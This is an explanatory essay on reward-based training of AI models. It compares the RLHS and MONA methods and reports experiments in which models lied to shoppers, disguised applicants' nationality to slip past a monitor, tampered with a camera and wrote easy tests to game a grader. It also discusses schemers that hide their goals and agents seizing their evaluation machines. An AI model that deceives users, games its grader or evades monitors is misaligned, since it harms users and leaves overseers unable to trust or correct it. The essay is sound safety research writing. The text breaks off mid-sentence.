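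But besides searching through more plans of the same kind, a stronger model may think of kinds of plan that the manager has never had to judge, and there is no reason to expect the old error rate to apply to them. An AI reviewer might find these plans easier to understand, but it could share the model's blind spots or have itself learned to please the manager. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks better graders and fixes for known exploits will help for the next few generations of models. He doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent AI under control.

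Carlsmith raises a different difficulty. A manager may be able to tell that a plan will make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will also do a lot of harm to people outside the company. If the developer cares about both, V has to include the harm, and the manager's error is large for every profitable plan whose harm the manager misses. A reward based on what actually happened after three years could include that harm. More accurate profit forecasts wouldn't fix the problem, and might make it worse by steering the model more precisely towards profitable plans with hidden harms.

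### When training settles for less than the maximum

Carlsmith says that pursuing the long-run goal could be a "near-max-reward" behaviour, so training could produce a goal-pursuer even if a reward-seeker would score slightly higher. Whether this is realistic depends on how the training algorithm treats small differences in reward. GRPO calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, so when nothing else varies, a tiny difference in reward has as much effect as a huge one. Suppose half the attempts in a group develop the product and score 10, and the other half write the report and score 11. The mean is 10.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the reports get an advantage of +1 and the products get −1. If the reports had scored 20, the advantages would have been the same.

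In practice, rewards vary for many other reasons. If these add variation with a standard deviation of 5, the average gap between the two advantages falls from 2 to about 0.2. Training then pushes towards the reports about a tenth as hard, and might end before the reports take over. Chance sends some updates the other way, but the average push is still towards the reports, so they would probably take over if training ran long enough.

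A stronger reason training might miss the highest reward is that it can reinforce only what the model tries. If the model writes a misleading report in one out of 10,000 attempts, a group of 128 attempts has about a 1.3% chance of containing one. A model that already pursues the firm's profit might hardly ever write a misleading report, so it might never learn that such reports earn more reward.

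Cotra discusses the related hope that training will favour honest strategies because they are simpler or more natural, even if they earn somewhat less reward. She considers relying on this "dangerous and brittle", because training would have to be powerful enough to produce a model that can transform the world, yet still fail to find a strategy that predictably earns more reward. She accepts that training is probably imperfect in many strange ways, but sees no reason to expect the particular imperfections that would help developers.

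A model could easily fail to learn to pursue the long-run goal even when doing so would earn the most reward. Suppose it can write a persuasive report or develop a durable product, and the developer has reduced the scoring error on the report to 5, so that the report scores 7 and the product scores 10. Early in training, the model is bad at developing products, and the ones it tries are worth only 3, so it learns to write reports. Later it becomes capable of developing the $10 million product, but by then it writes a report almost every time. Training has hardly any products to compare with the reports, so the model doesn't learn to develop them. To avoid this, the developer must either use an overseer who is hard to impress while the model is still bad at developing products, or keep making the model try alternatives as it improves.

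## Judging actions before or after their consequences appear

A manager who scores an AI model's plan before seeing the results has to predict them, and the model can influence that prediction through what it writes. The manager could instead wait for the results, or simulate them, before scoring the plan. But then the model benefits from anything that makes the results look good, including earlier steps that made them harder to judge.

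Two papers propose training methods to address these dangers, but they give opposite advice about when to give feedback. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) recommends hindsight feedback, which an evaluator gives after seeing real or simulated consequences. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends foresight feedback, which an overseer gives before any consequences appear.

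### Shoppers who believe the chatbot

Suppose a shopper needs a television with an 8K screen and asks a shop's chatbot which one to buy. The chatbot can see that none of the shop's televisions has 8K. If it claims that one does, the shopper buys it, rates the conversation highly and finds out the truth later. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) collects the rating at the end of the conversation, so it rewards the false answer.

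Liang and colleagues describe two ways to estimate how well the shopper will do. Let EU(*s*, *z*) be the shopper's expected utility if the facts are *s* and the conversation has left them in state of mind *z*. Then

foresight value = average of EU(*s*, *z*) over the facts the shopper now believes

hindsight value = average of EU(*s*, *z*) over the facts a world model predicts

In both formulas, the conversation affects what the shopper does, such as whether they buy the television, and in the first it also affects what they expect to get. The researchers keep the conversation out of the prompt for the world model, which simulates what happens next, so the chatbot's claims can't change the simulated outcome.

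In the experiments, buying nothing scores 0, buying an unsuitable product scores −1, and buying a suitable one scores the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. If a lie convinces a shopper that they have bought the cheapest 8K television, the purchase has a foresight value of 1 but a hindsight value of −1, because the television isn't 8K. An honest answer leads the shopper to buy nothing, which scores 0 either way, so the lie scores higher than the honest answer under foresight feedback and lower under hindsight feedback.

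The researchers trained two small language models as shopping advisers. In each scenario, the shopper had to ask the adviser about three products with eight features each. A larger model played the shopper, simulated the outcomes and compared pairs of conversations, producing 10,000 comparisons for training. With "partial hindsight", the larger model saw only limited information about the purchase before judging. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1.

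| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, larger world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, chatbot's own model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Liang and colleagues found that training on immediate feedback produced a chatbot that got almost perfect ratings but left shoppers worse off than if they had bought nothing. Feedback given after seeing simulated outcomes helped, even when a weaker model simulated them less accurately. This is encouraging because no developer will have a perfect simulator. They found the same pattern with restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses.

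The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and the other with hindsight, on 200 people. Ten people used each version in each of ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service, and those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirements. Everyone then gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

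| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Later rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who looked only at the first ratings would have slightly preferred the chatbot that misled people. The study is good evidence that immediate approval can hide a large difference in quality, though the setting was simple, with participants choosing from a few fixed questions and receiving prewritten answers.

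The training also affected other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up information, average accuracy was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after training on immediate shopping feedback, and 0.50 after hindsight training. Liang and colleagues published the final version of the paper in July 2026.

### From televisions to business plans

The simulation is harder to protect from the model being trained when that model writes business plans. A world model can simulate a purchase without reading the conversation that led to it, but it has to read a plan to simulate it, and persuasive writing could mislead it much as it misleads a manager. As with other forecasts, training would also favour whatever the world model overrates, even if the model being trained did nothing to cause the error.

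A simulation also has to run far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator sees *N* steps of the future, the estimated difference between two policies' total utilities is wrong by at most

γ^(*N*+1) × (*r*_max − *r*_min) / (1 − γ)

where *r*_max and *r*_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards in one step. If each step is a month and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the limit is 99 times the monthly range when *N* is 0, and still 88 times after a year of hindsight. This is the worst case, but it shows how little a short simulation guarantees when the results arrive slowly. The researchers acknowledge that a single simple query to a world model may not be enough for complicated processes with many stages.

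Hindsight can also reward luck. Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of earning $5 million and a 90% chance of losing $1 million, so it loses $0.4 million on average. A manager who sees it succeed may still give it a high score. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) argues more generally that feedback based only on what happened doesn't distinguish results the model could have anticipated from those it couldn't. A developer with a simulator can run the plan many times and average the results, but a real firm will try it only once.

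### Reward hacks that take several steps

Farquhar and colleagues worry about a different failure, reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers would reject if they understood it. They call it single-step if one bad action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot tells a user what they want to hear. Multi-step reward hacking requires a combination of two or more steps. For example, the model might first weaken the way someone will measure its work, and then do work that only looks good by that measure.

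The researchers expect the multi-step kind to be much harder to catch. There are many more possible sequences of actions than single actions, an early step can spoil the evaluation of a later one, and a long sequence can lead to situations that no overseer understands.

Their method is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action *a* in situation *s* that maximises

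*r*(*s*, *a*) + E[γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + γ³*r*₃ + …]

where *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the later rewards. MONA looks for the action that maximises

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer looks ahead, but training doesn't pass any later reward back to the action.

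Suppose a model first chooses how a firm will count its sales, and then spends a month trying to increase them. It can choose a sound method or a flawed one that will let it report sales that never happened.

| Method of counting | Score now | Score after the month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Flawed | 0.8 | 9 | 9.8 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning without discounting favours the flawed method because its total reward is higher. MONA compares only the sound method's 1 with the flawed method's 0.8, so it favours the sound method. The overseer doesn't have to find the flaw, as long as the flawed method looks slightly worse. If the two methods looked equally good, MONA wouldn't push the model either way, and if the flawed one looked better, MONA would teach the model to choose it.

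Farquhar and colleagues prove a more general version of this. Under MONA, a model has an incentive to control its current situation, its immediate reward and the approval for its current action, but nothing later. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about what it is doing now. The proof covers only incentives, so a model that learned a long scheme elsewhere might still carry it out.

### What the experiments found

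The researchers compared the two methods in three settings, using the same scores at each step for both. In the first, a version of Google's Gemini wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. Another model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but its instructions included nothing about whether the tests covered the whole problem.

Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but very easy tests. Its reward rose, but its programs did badly on thorough tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less reward and wrote better programs.

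In an interview, the podcast host Daniel Filan asked David Lindner, who worked on MONA, why it didn't also teach the model to write easy tests, since such tests were correct. Lindner thought this was probably mainly because the scoring model slightly favored thorough tests, despite its instructions. He considers this realistic, because a person who couldn't judge the tests properly would still find very repetitive ones odd. But it means the result depends on the overseer having roughly the right instincts.

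In the second setting, the model assessed loan applications. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model had to rewrite each application without the nationality, then decide using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to pass on the nationality in a disguised form. It almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as high as it could without using nationality, and the same change did not affect its performance.

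The monitor wasn't the main cause of the disguise. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information. They suspect the original model already tended not to mention nationality, so it found the disguised method first.

The third setting was a four-by-four grid on which an agent had to push a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected the box going in, and an agent that interfered with the camera could collect the reward twice. Heath (2026) confirmed the main contrast in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using data the MONA team released. A neural network trained with ordinary reinforcement learning hacked 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. One trained with MONA never hacked and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

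Farquhar and colleagues also report an unsuccessful experiment in which two models bid against each other in a series of auctions and could have earned more by taking turns to win cheaply. Ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes led the models to try this, but they never settled on it, so there was no multi-step strategy for MONA to prevent.

The experiments are strong evidence that cutting off later rewards can change what a model learns, even when the overseer's scores stay the same. They are weaker evidence about long tasks, because the language models took only two steps. In the grid, the researchers also calculated the approval from a policy that already did the task properly, which a manager teaching a model to run a company wouldn't have.

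### When approval is inaccurate or depends on results

On the grid, Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, and a fully myopic agent did the task less reliably as they added more. Letting the agent optimise over several steps helped it cope with the errors, but too many steps brought the hacking back. Even with large errors, they found a number of steps that gave good performance without hacking.

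They could find it because they knew what the hack looked like. A developer who can't recognise a hack would have trouble telling whether five steps are safe but six are too many. Random errors are also easier to tolerate than predictable ones, which a model can learn to exploit.

Heath replaced the perfect approval with a learned version. One classifier predicted how likely the agent was to do the task properly, another predicted how likely it was to hack, and the reward was the first prediction minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most configurations only once. Heath also points out that an agent that mostly fails has little chance to hack. The result is therefore weak evidence that learned approval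 is safe, and it doesn't rule out that more training would make the agent competent.

The most serious problem appeared when approval depended on results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model, which no longer learned, read each rewritten application and make the decision. They used the score for that decision as the approval for the rewriting. Because the frozen copy finished the task, the model in training couldn't coordinate with its future self. But hacking returned even though each update was still myopic, because the model learned to influence the frozen copy, which began using nationality without any explicit mention of it.

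### Six ways to build approval

Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways to produce the approval, from the safest to the one that offers no protection. In the company example, they would work like this:

1. **The manager predicts how they would finish the job.** A step earns approval only if it would help the manager carry out their own plan. This is among the safest options, but the model can't learn a strategy that the manager couldn't complete.
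2. **The manager predicts how useful the step will be to the model.** The manager doesn't need to be able to carry out the plan, only to see why the step helps. This allows better strategies, because judging a plan is often easier than inventing one. Farquhar and colleagues expect it to be the right choice in many cases, and their main experiments used it.
3. **The manager asks a stronger predictor.** This could be a prediction market or a research team. It lets the model use strategies the manager doesn't understand, but the predictor may foresee a high score without mentioning that the model will get it by cheating.
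4. **The manager finishes the job in a simulation.** The score then reflects simulated results. This prevents hacks that the manager would almost never complete, but the model can nudge the manager into completing one by accident, as it did with the frozen copy in the loan task.
5. **The model finishes the job in a simulation.** With a perfect simulator, the incentives are much the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning. With an imperfect one, the model at least has no incentive to exploit things that exist only in the real world.
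6. **The model finishes the job in the real world.** The manager waits for the final result and calculates the approval from it, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

As approval depends more on results, the model can generally earn a higher measured reward, though some of that may come from hacking. Scoring plans with an accurate AI forecaster would be an example of the third option. RLHS is closest to the fourth, except that a simulated customer, rather than the manager, finishes the job.

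Better prediction can therefore make approval less safe. In the interview, Filan described the danger of an overseer who can tell that a scheme will make money but not that it will do so dishonestly. An overseer who didn't foresee the scheme's success wouldn't reward it, and one who saw exactly how it would succeed would reject it. Filan's example was a new corporate structure that will predictably raise profits for reasons the overseer hasn't understood. Lindner thought this combination of good foresight and poor understanding was less likely than either extreme, but agreed that a prediction market could produce it.

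### What a developer gives up

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA may produce less capable models. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. The researchers say it would be "difficult, if not impossible" to learn such a move with MONA, because the overseer wouldn't have approved of it. A company could similarly miss an excellent strategy if no manager recognised its value in advance.

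An agent trained with MONA can still do better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval is the value function of an expert's policy, the best myopic policy does at least as well as the expert from every situation. This policy makes the best choice now, assuming the expert will take over afterwards, whereas a perfect imitator would only match the expert.

Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubted that the famous move was a good example. Lee Sedol took it seriously at once, so a top player might have approved of it after some thought. Filan thought some openings that AIs discovered would be harder to teach, because players had to look about ten moves ahead to see why they worked. He suggested training a Go program with MONA, using a strong amateur's judgement, and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur. Lindner liked the idea and expected a model trained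 this way to become much better than its overseers at some tasks. He compared this to how he can recognise a good research proposal that he couldn't have thought of himself.

Lindner would make each step as long as possible without giving the model enough time to do catastrophic harm or set up something irreversible. For example, a developer could stop an agent after an hour and ask whether its approach was good, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the final result. This requires much more judgement from the overseer, and Lindner thought producing the feedback would probably cost more than the simpler training would save.

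Farquhar and colleagues describe a case where the tradeoff might be worthwhile. They imagine an agent that is trained to make a profit using a computer and discovers that it can do so through online extortion. Nobody expected this, but a basic security monitor detects it. If the developer then uses the monitor's warnings as a penalty in ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent might learn to disguise the extortion instead of stopping. With MONA, disguising it wouldn't earn more approval, because the overseer wouldn't see that as useful.

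The researchers compare training against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, which leaves resistant bacteria alive. In 2025 they still thought MONA was probably unnecessary for current systems and recommended better monitoring first. They expected this advice to change once developers could no longer rely on detecting and fixing hacks. The case for changing it looks stronger now that OpenAI's agents have taken over the computers that ran their evaluation, although people detected the takeover.

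### Does approval only move the prediction to the overseer?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo criticised myopic training in 2020, before MONA existed. Rohin Shah, later the senior researcher on the MONA paper, defended it. They disagreed about whether such training makes a model safer, though both accepted that it doesn't stop the model from planning far ahead, since accurate approval and a matching reward favour the same actions.

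Ngo thought myopic training would be much harder than ordinary training, because the overseer has to work out in advance which actions will succeed. If an agent sends an email, ordinary training can wait to reward it until a good reply arrives, but a myopic overseer has to judge the email as soon as the agent sends it. Ngo accepted that plans lasting years or decades need some prediction whatever the method, but saw no reason to ignore the consequences that appear sooner. Shah replied that someone has to predict the long-term effects, and that developers can't yet trust the agent to do this according to what people value.

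Shah's main argument was that a small mistake in a reward can make a disastrous plan optimal, while a small mistake in approval is unlikely to. In one well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles instead of racing. A person judging each action wouldn't have approved of the circling. Ngo answered that a person watching that closely could just as well correct the reward.

Ngo also doubted that approval would remove the incentive to seek power. Suppose an overseer approves of whatever will help an agent collect more berries. Power and resources help with that, so the overseer will approve of gaining them. Shah expected the overseer to object after seeing the agent try to take over the world. Ngo thought a reward could penalise the same behaviour if the overseer noticed it.

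Ngo's most detailed argument concerned manipulation. In his example, a model writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and an overseer approves each paragraph according to how well the finished book will sell. The model plans to include propaganda in favour of AI. To score the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book. If they imagine it in enough detail, the propaganda may influence them to reward that paragraph. But Ngo doubted that an overseer who couldn't imagine the book in that much detail could teach the model to write a good novel. He applied the same argument to building a rocket, where the overseer has to know months ahead which nuts and bolts the rocket will need.

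Lindner partly accepted this when Filan raised it in the interview. He said that a manipulative long-term policy could be optimal under MONA, but that training would be much less likely to find it. Training improves a policy by small changes, and the overseer would have to approve each one before the manipulation was complete. Filan offered a counterexample in which an AI happens to make a chemical that slightly clouds the overseer's judgement. The overseer imagines feeling pleased later, approves of the chemical now, and so encourages stronger versions. Lindner agreed that MONA would fail there, because the future result had influenced the approval.

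Shah had suggested that an overseer could watch everything the agent did and then approve or reject each action separately. This would solve much of the problem with the email, because the overseer would already have seen the reply. But Ngo pointed out that it would bring back multi-step manipulation. If ten actions together mislead the overseer into thinking the result is wonderful, the overseer will approve all ten, and training will reinforce them just as it would if it passed a final reward back to them. Shah agreed that an overseer worried about manipulation over ten actions shouldn't let the agent take ten actions before judging them. The loan experiment later gave Ngo's point some support, since basing approval on the final decision was enough to bring the hacking back.

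Much of the remaining disagreement was about how people judge actions. Ngo thought an overseer would mostly have to predict an action's consequences and decide how good they were. Shah thought people often rely on learned habits and rules, and hoped that AI assistance would make the overseer more capable than the agent. He conceded that an overseer training a more intelligent agent would probably have to focus on consequences.

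MONA's experiments support Shah's claim that approval can lead to safer behaviour than passing rewards back. They don't test Ngo's argument about the novel, because none of the overseers had to understand a long and original plan. In the loan task, for example, the monitor only had to detect whether the model mentioned nationality. Testing Ngo's argument would require an overseer good enough to teach a difficult long-term strategy, and a manipulative version of that strategy that could influence the overseer's predictions.

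### Where RLHS and MONA conflict

The shopping chatbot's lie is a single-step hack, which MONA isn't meant to prevent. Lindner notes that ordinary RLHF already resembles MONA, because it usually optimises one response at a time for a person's approval. The chatbot learned from this kind of immediate judgement. Hindsight training wasn't designed to stop a model from arranging its own future evaluation, and Liang and colleagues didn't test whether it would.

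The two methods conflict when the developer has a good simulation of the results and must decide whether to base the reward on it. Farquhar and colleagues cite RLHS and present the loan experiment as an example of how hindsight feedback can fail. They prefer to keep foresight feedback and use other methods to stop the overseer from being fooled by a single step.

RLHS keeps the chatbot's claims separate from the simulated facts, but the chatbot still influences what the shopper buys, just as the rewritten application influenced the frozen copy's decision in the loan experiment. This influence is useful in the shop, where the score measures whether the shopper got a suitable product at a good price, but it was harmful in the loan task, where the score went up when the decision used nationality. Judging actions in hindsight works well if the developer would be happy with anything that produces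 a high score.

The table shows how the two methods could fail on the same choices for a firm. Amounts are three-year profits in millions of dollars, and the scores after simulation come from the firm's simulated accounts.

| Action | True worth | Score on first reading | Score after simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop a durable product | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Write a persuasive report | 2 | 11 | 2 |
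| Change how the firm records sales | −5 | 1 | 15 |

The new sales records do nothing useful, but they later let the model report profits that don't exist. Foresight feedback rewards the persuasive report, and hindsight feedback rewards the new records. The manager could fix the first problem by checking the report's claims against facts the model doesn't control. This would have worked in the shop too, where anyone with the product details could have caught the lie without simulating a purchase. Fixing the second would require the simulation to include an auditor good enough to find the false sales.

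MONA seems the better choice if checking each step is easier than finding every way to fake the final result. Hindsight seems better if the final result is hard to fake and the main danger is a persuasive model. A company probably faces both faked results and persuasive models, and its accounts are harder to fake than an opinion but easier than a television's resolution.

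## What high reward does not reveal about a model's goal

Suppose the manager judges plans so well that pursuing three-year profit earns the most reward. Training will then favour the decisions that a model pursuing that profit would make. But the manager scores only what the model does and writes, so a model with a completely different goal earns just as much reward if that goal leads it to the same decisions.

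*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) explains that a reward-seeker behaves just like a model that wants to do what the developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend. More varied training tasks may not distinguish the two. If a model has learned to favour quick cash, the developer can add cases where quick cash reduces three-year profit, and the model will lose reward on them. But a reward-seeker that understands the manager will get the new cases right too.

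### Four models and one decision

Suppose a food distributor's cold-storage units are getting old. Replacing them costs $2 million now and will save $5 million in breakdown costs over the next three years. The manager knows this and gives the highest score to recommending replacement. Four very different models could make that recommendation.

A goal-pursuer recommends replacement because it raises profit, while a reward-seeker recommends it because it expects a high score. A schemer has some other long-run goal and seeks a high score so that training won't change that goal and the developer will give it more influence. The last model has no overall aim, only a set of habits, including recommending new equipment when the prompt describes old equipment and rising repair bills.

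The table shows what each model might do once the grading changes or stops.

| Model | A new manager rewards this quarter's cash | Nobody grades the decision, and the model knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-pursuer | Replaces the units | Replaces the units |
| Reward-seeker | Keeps the old units | Hard to predict |
| Schemer | Keeps the old units while it needs high scores | Does whatever helps its own goal |
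| Set of habits | Replaces the units until training changes the habit | Replaces the units if the case looks familiar |

The goal-pursuer and the set of habits may act differently if the firm plans to close the warehouse next month. New units would be a waste of money, but a model that reacts to repair bills might still buy them. The schemer might spend the $2 million on computers for its own purposes if it expects nobody to notice. A far-sighted goal-pursuer could also give in to the new manager to stop training from changing its goal. It would then behave like a schemer, even though it has the goal the developer wanted.

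The reward-seeker is hard to predict because its goal no longer clearly applies, a problem Alex Mallen discusses in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026). It might always act as if it could be in training, because a model that slacks off whenever it wrongly thinks nobody is grading it will earn less reward. In that case, it would replace the units. But once it believes the grading has stopped, it might instead rely more on its other motives, and training may have revealed little about them. Real models will probably have mixed motives, so a small concern for something other than reward could matter much more after training than during it.

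Mallen also describes an "honest test" for reward-seekers. The developers give a model control of its own reward in an isolated system, truthfully tell it so, and see whether it sets the reward to the maximum. A pure reward-seeker should do this even if it knows the developers will retrain it afterwards. A schemer should refuse, because it wants the developers to keep using it, so refusing doesn't show that a model has the intended goal. The model may also not believe the offer. If developers train away every failure, the resulting model may be better at hiding its motives.

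The goal-pursuer is at a disadvantage to the reward-seeker and the schemer in one respect. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) predict a model's motives by asking which ones cause training to keep them. A reward-seeker aims at reward, which directly causes training to strengthen its motive. A schemer aims at something it can get only if its motive survives. A goal-pursuer aims at three-year profit, which arrives too late to affect training and doesn't depend on the motive surviving. Profit goes together with high reward only because the developer designed the scores that way.

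### Simplicity and wasted reasoning

A single goal that works in every task may take less of a network's capacity than thousands of separate habits. Training also strengthens such a goal more often, because when a model has no habit for a task but works out what would score well, the update strengthens whatever general motive led it to do so. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to how language models learn general patterns instead of memorising every text. They add that habits could still be enough if developers use only a few kinds of grading, since one habit for each kind might earn full reward.

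Simplicity doesn't clearly favour a model that pursues the goal itself over one that pursues a high score. "Raise the firm's profit" is a simple goal, but if training also includes geometry and programming, the model needs another motive for those tasks. "Get a high score" works for all of them. "Do what the developer asked" is just as general, and a model with that goal would pursue profit when told to. But it earns the highest reward only if the graders reward what the developers asked for.

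There is also a counting argument for expecting schemers. Almost any long-run goal could give a model a reason to earn high reward now and use its influence later, so schemers can have a vast number of goals, whereas reward-seekers have only a few. I think this is weak evidence by itself, because training doesn't pick goals at random. A goal that is easy to describe may be very unlikely to develop in a model that has spent months learning to run a business.

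The main argument against expecting schemers is that they do extra reasoning. Carlsmith points out that a schemer has to decide to pursue reward, while other models don't. Mallen describes this as a rule under which the model seeks reward only when doing so serves its long-run goal. If seeking reward always serves that goal during training, the rule never makes a difference and may gradually disappear. The model would then seek reward for its own sake.

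A schemer may need very little extra reasoning, though. It doesn't have to reconsider its plan before recommending each refrigerator. It can rely on habits and think about its goal only when it sees an unusual opportunity. Strong pressure for speed would also favour a model that acts on habit over all the others, since habits don't require reasoning about a distant aim. Nobody has measured how strong these pressures are in a large model, so a developer can't use them to predict which of the four models to expect.

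### What pretraining supplies

Before a language model receives any reward, it learns to predict human text in pretraining, and so picks up human ways of acting. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes argues that this makes a chatbot's kindness fairly trustworthy, because it largely comes from imitating people, most of whom really care about others. He thinks an agent that learns mainly from rewards would have no such reason to care, and that if it seemed kind, it would most likely be acting kindly only while this was useful.

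Pretraining also affects what a model tries. Mallen and Shlegeris note that many current models probably finish training without discovering ways to cheat that would have raised their reward. These models' behaviour therefore stays closer to what pretraining taught them.

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) shows how a small initial difference can grow. Suppose a model has several ways of thinking about a task, and way *i* has probability πᵢ and average reward rᵢ. The training update to its score (the number that determines its probability) is proportional to

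πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward over all of them. Say the model thinks about profit in 6% of attempts and about pleasing the manager in 4%, and both always earn 1. In the other 90% it fails and earns 0. The average reward is 0.1, so the update is 0.06 × 0.9 = 0.054 for thinking about profit and 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036 for pleasing the manager. Both become more common, but thinking about profit pulls further ahead, although it earns no more reward. With the percentages reversed, pleasing the manager would pull ahead.

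Geodesic's researchers simulated runs that began with different mixtures of aligned and misaligned thinking. Success in training rose identically in every run, but only the run that began with mostly aligned thinking turned out well in new situations. They also found that chance in the first few updates could decide which way of thinking took over, especially with small groups of attempts and large updates.

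*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) reports a similar effect in a real language model. The researchers built a model that could act as either of two characters, Alice or Bob, and gave it two sets of the same underlying questions. Training on Bob's set improved the model's accuracy on that set but reduced its accuracy on Alice's to 0%. The model could still answer the questions, but it had come to act as Bob nearly all the time. Because the researchers deliberately built both characters into the model, the experiment shows that training can select between motives this way, but not that it usually does.

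Starting with the intended way of thinking protects a model much less when another way of thinking gets more reward. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest work succeeds 80% of the time and cheating always works. A model that rarely cheats at the start of training first learns to work honestly, but switches to cheating with enough further training. So a developer who hopes a model will keep the concern for profit it learned in pretraining still needs a manager who is hard to fool.

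### Reward as a target and reward as a shaping force

Reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a model earned a high score by noticing worn compressors and working out the cost of a breakdown, training makes it more likely to do those things again. Training strengthens thoughts about the score only if the model was having them and they helped. For this reason, AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that people were wrong to assume that reinforcement learning produces models that want reward.

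Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, much as training selects models for high reward, but people mostly want other things, such as food and friendship. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen notes that curiosity and a desire for status both helped some of our ancestors but lead to quite different choices in modern life. He adds that much of what people want comes from culture, and that AIs may also change their goals after training by reflecting on them or by sharing memories. If they do, even knowing exactly what a model's goal is at the end of training wouldn't be enough to tell what it will want later.

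Byrnes gives an example of a learned goal that overrides reward. Many people avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking them would be highly rewarding. A model that has learned to value profit might likewise refuse to tamper with its score, since tampering would lead to updates that made it care less about profit.

Turner has since changed part of his argument. In *2025-Era “Reward Hacking” Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he writes that he had expected models to learn about reward only late in training, after they had formed other goals. He had overlooked that language models already understand reward from pretraining, so training can strengthen thoughts about it from the start. He still predicts that ordinary training alone won't produce a model that reliably prefers getting reward to finishing the task when it can't do both.

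Turner doesn't regard most cheating as evidence of such a preference. A model that passes tests by writing the expected answers into a program has found an unintended way to meet the specification, but it need not care about its test score. Some people who replied to him were less sure. One thought it quite plausible that AIs would care about the reward itself, and suggested that people avoid drugs largely because taking them is a bad way to get reward over a lifetime. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, the writer Gwern has also objected that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

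I find Turner's argument convincing against the idea that models must want reward by definition, but it is less reassuring for the profit example. A model could ignore the number stored in the computer and still care about impressing the manager, which is enough to make it write misleading reports. Højmark and colleagues count a model as a reward-seeker if its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. Such a model may want approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and the developer has to worry about both kinds.

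### Reward for the episode or for one action

Mallen divides reward-seekers further. Some care about the reward for a whole episode. Others care only about the "return" on their current action, which is the sum of the discounted rewards from that point on:

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

Basic policy-gradient training reinforces each action according to its return. If the only reward comes at the end of an episode and the discount factor γ is 1, every action in the episode has the same return. Both kinds of model then behave alike, so the developer can't tell from high reward which kind they have.

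The two goals can lead to different choices when the developer scores each step separately, as in MONA. In the earlier choice between two ways of counting sales, a model whose goal is the highest total score for the episode chooses the flawed method, while a model whose goal is only the highest return on its current action chooses the sound one, because MONA excludes later scores from that return.

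Mallen suggests that developers could use this to make reward-seekers safer. They would train the model with separate approval for each step, then stop giving approval at deployment and base all reward on the final result. Each action's return would then equal the reward for the whole task, so the model should work as hard as one that cares about reward over the whole episode. But taking over the reward system would require many actions, and the model would have to choose each one to help later actions whose rewards it doesn't care about.

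He doesn't find this very reassuring, because the actions might cooperate. Once a model controlled its rewards, it would lose almost nothing by rewarding the earlier actions that had helped, so a slight willingness to return favours might be enough. MONA might instead produce a set of habits. And if each action is a single token, the model may not have enough computation in one action to work out how to raise its return.

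A reward-seeker's behavior also depends on what it counts as an episode. Even if training scored each plan separately, the model might treat three years of running the firm as one long episode, which would give it the time and a motive to gain control of the scoring.

### A toy model of how reward-seeking spreads

*Physics of RL* (2026), a blog post, uses a simple mathematical model to ask when training will make a model reason about reward. On any one task, the expected reward is

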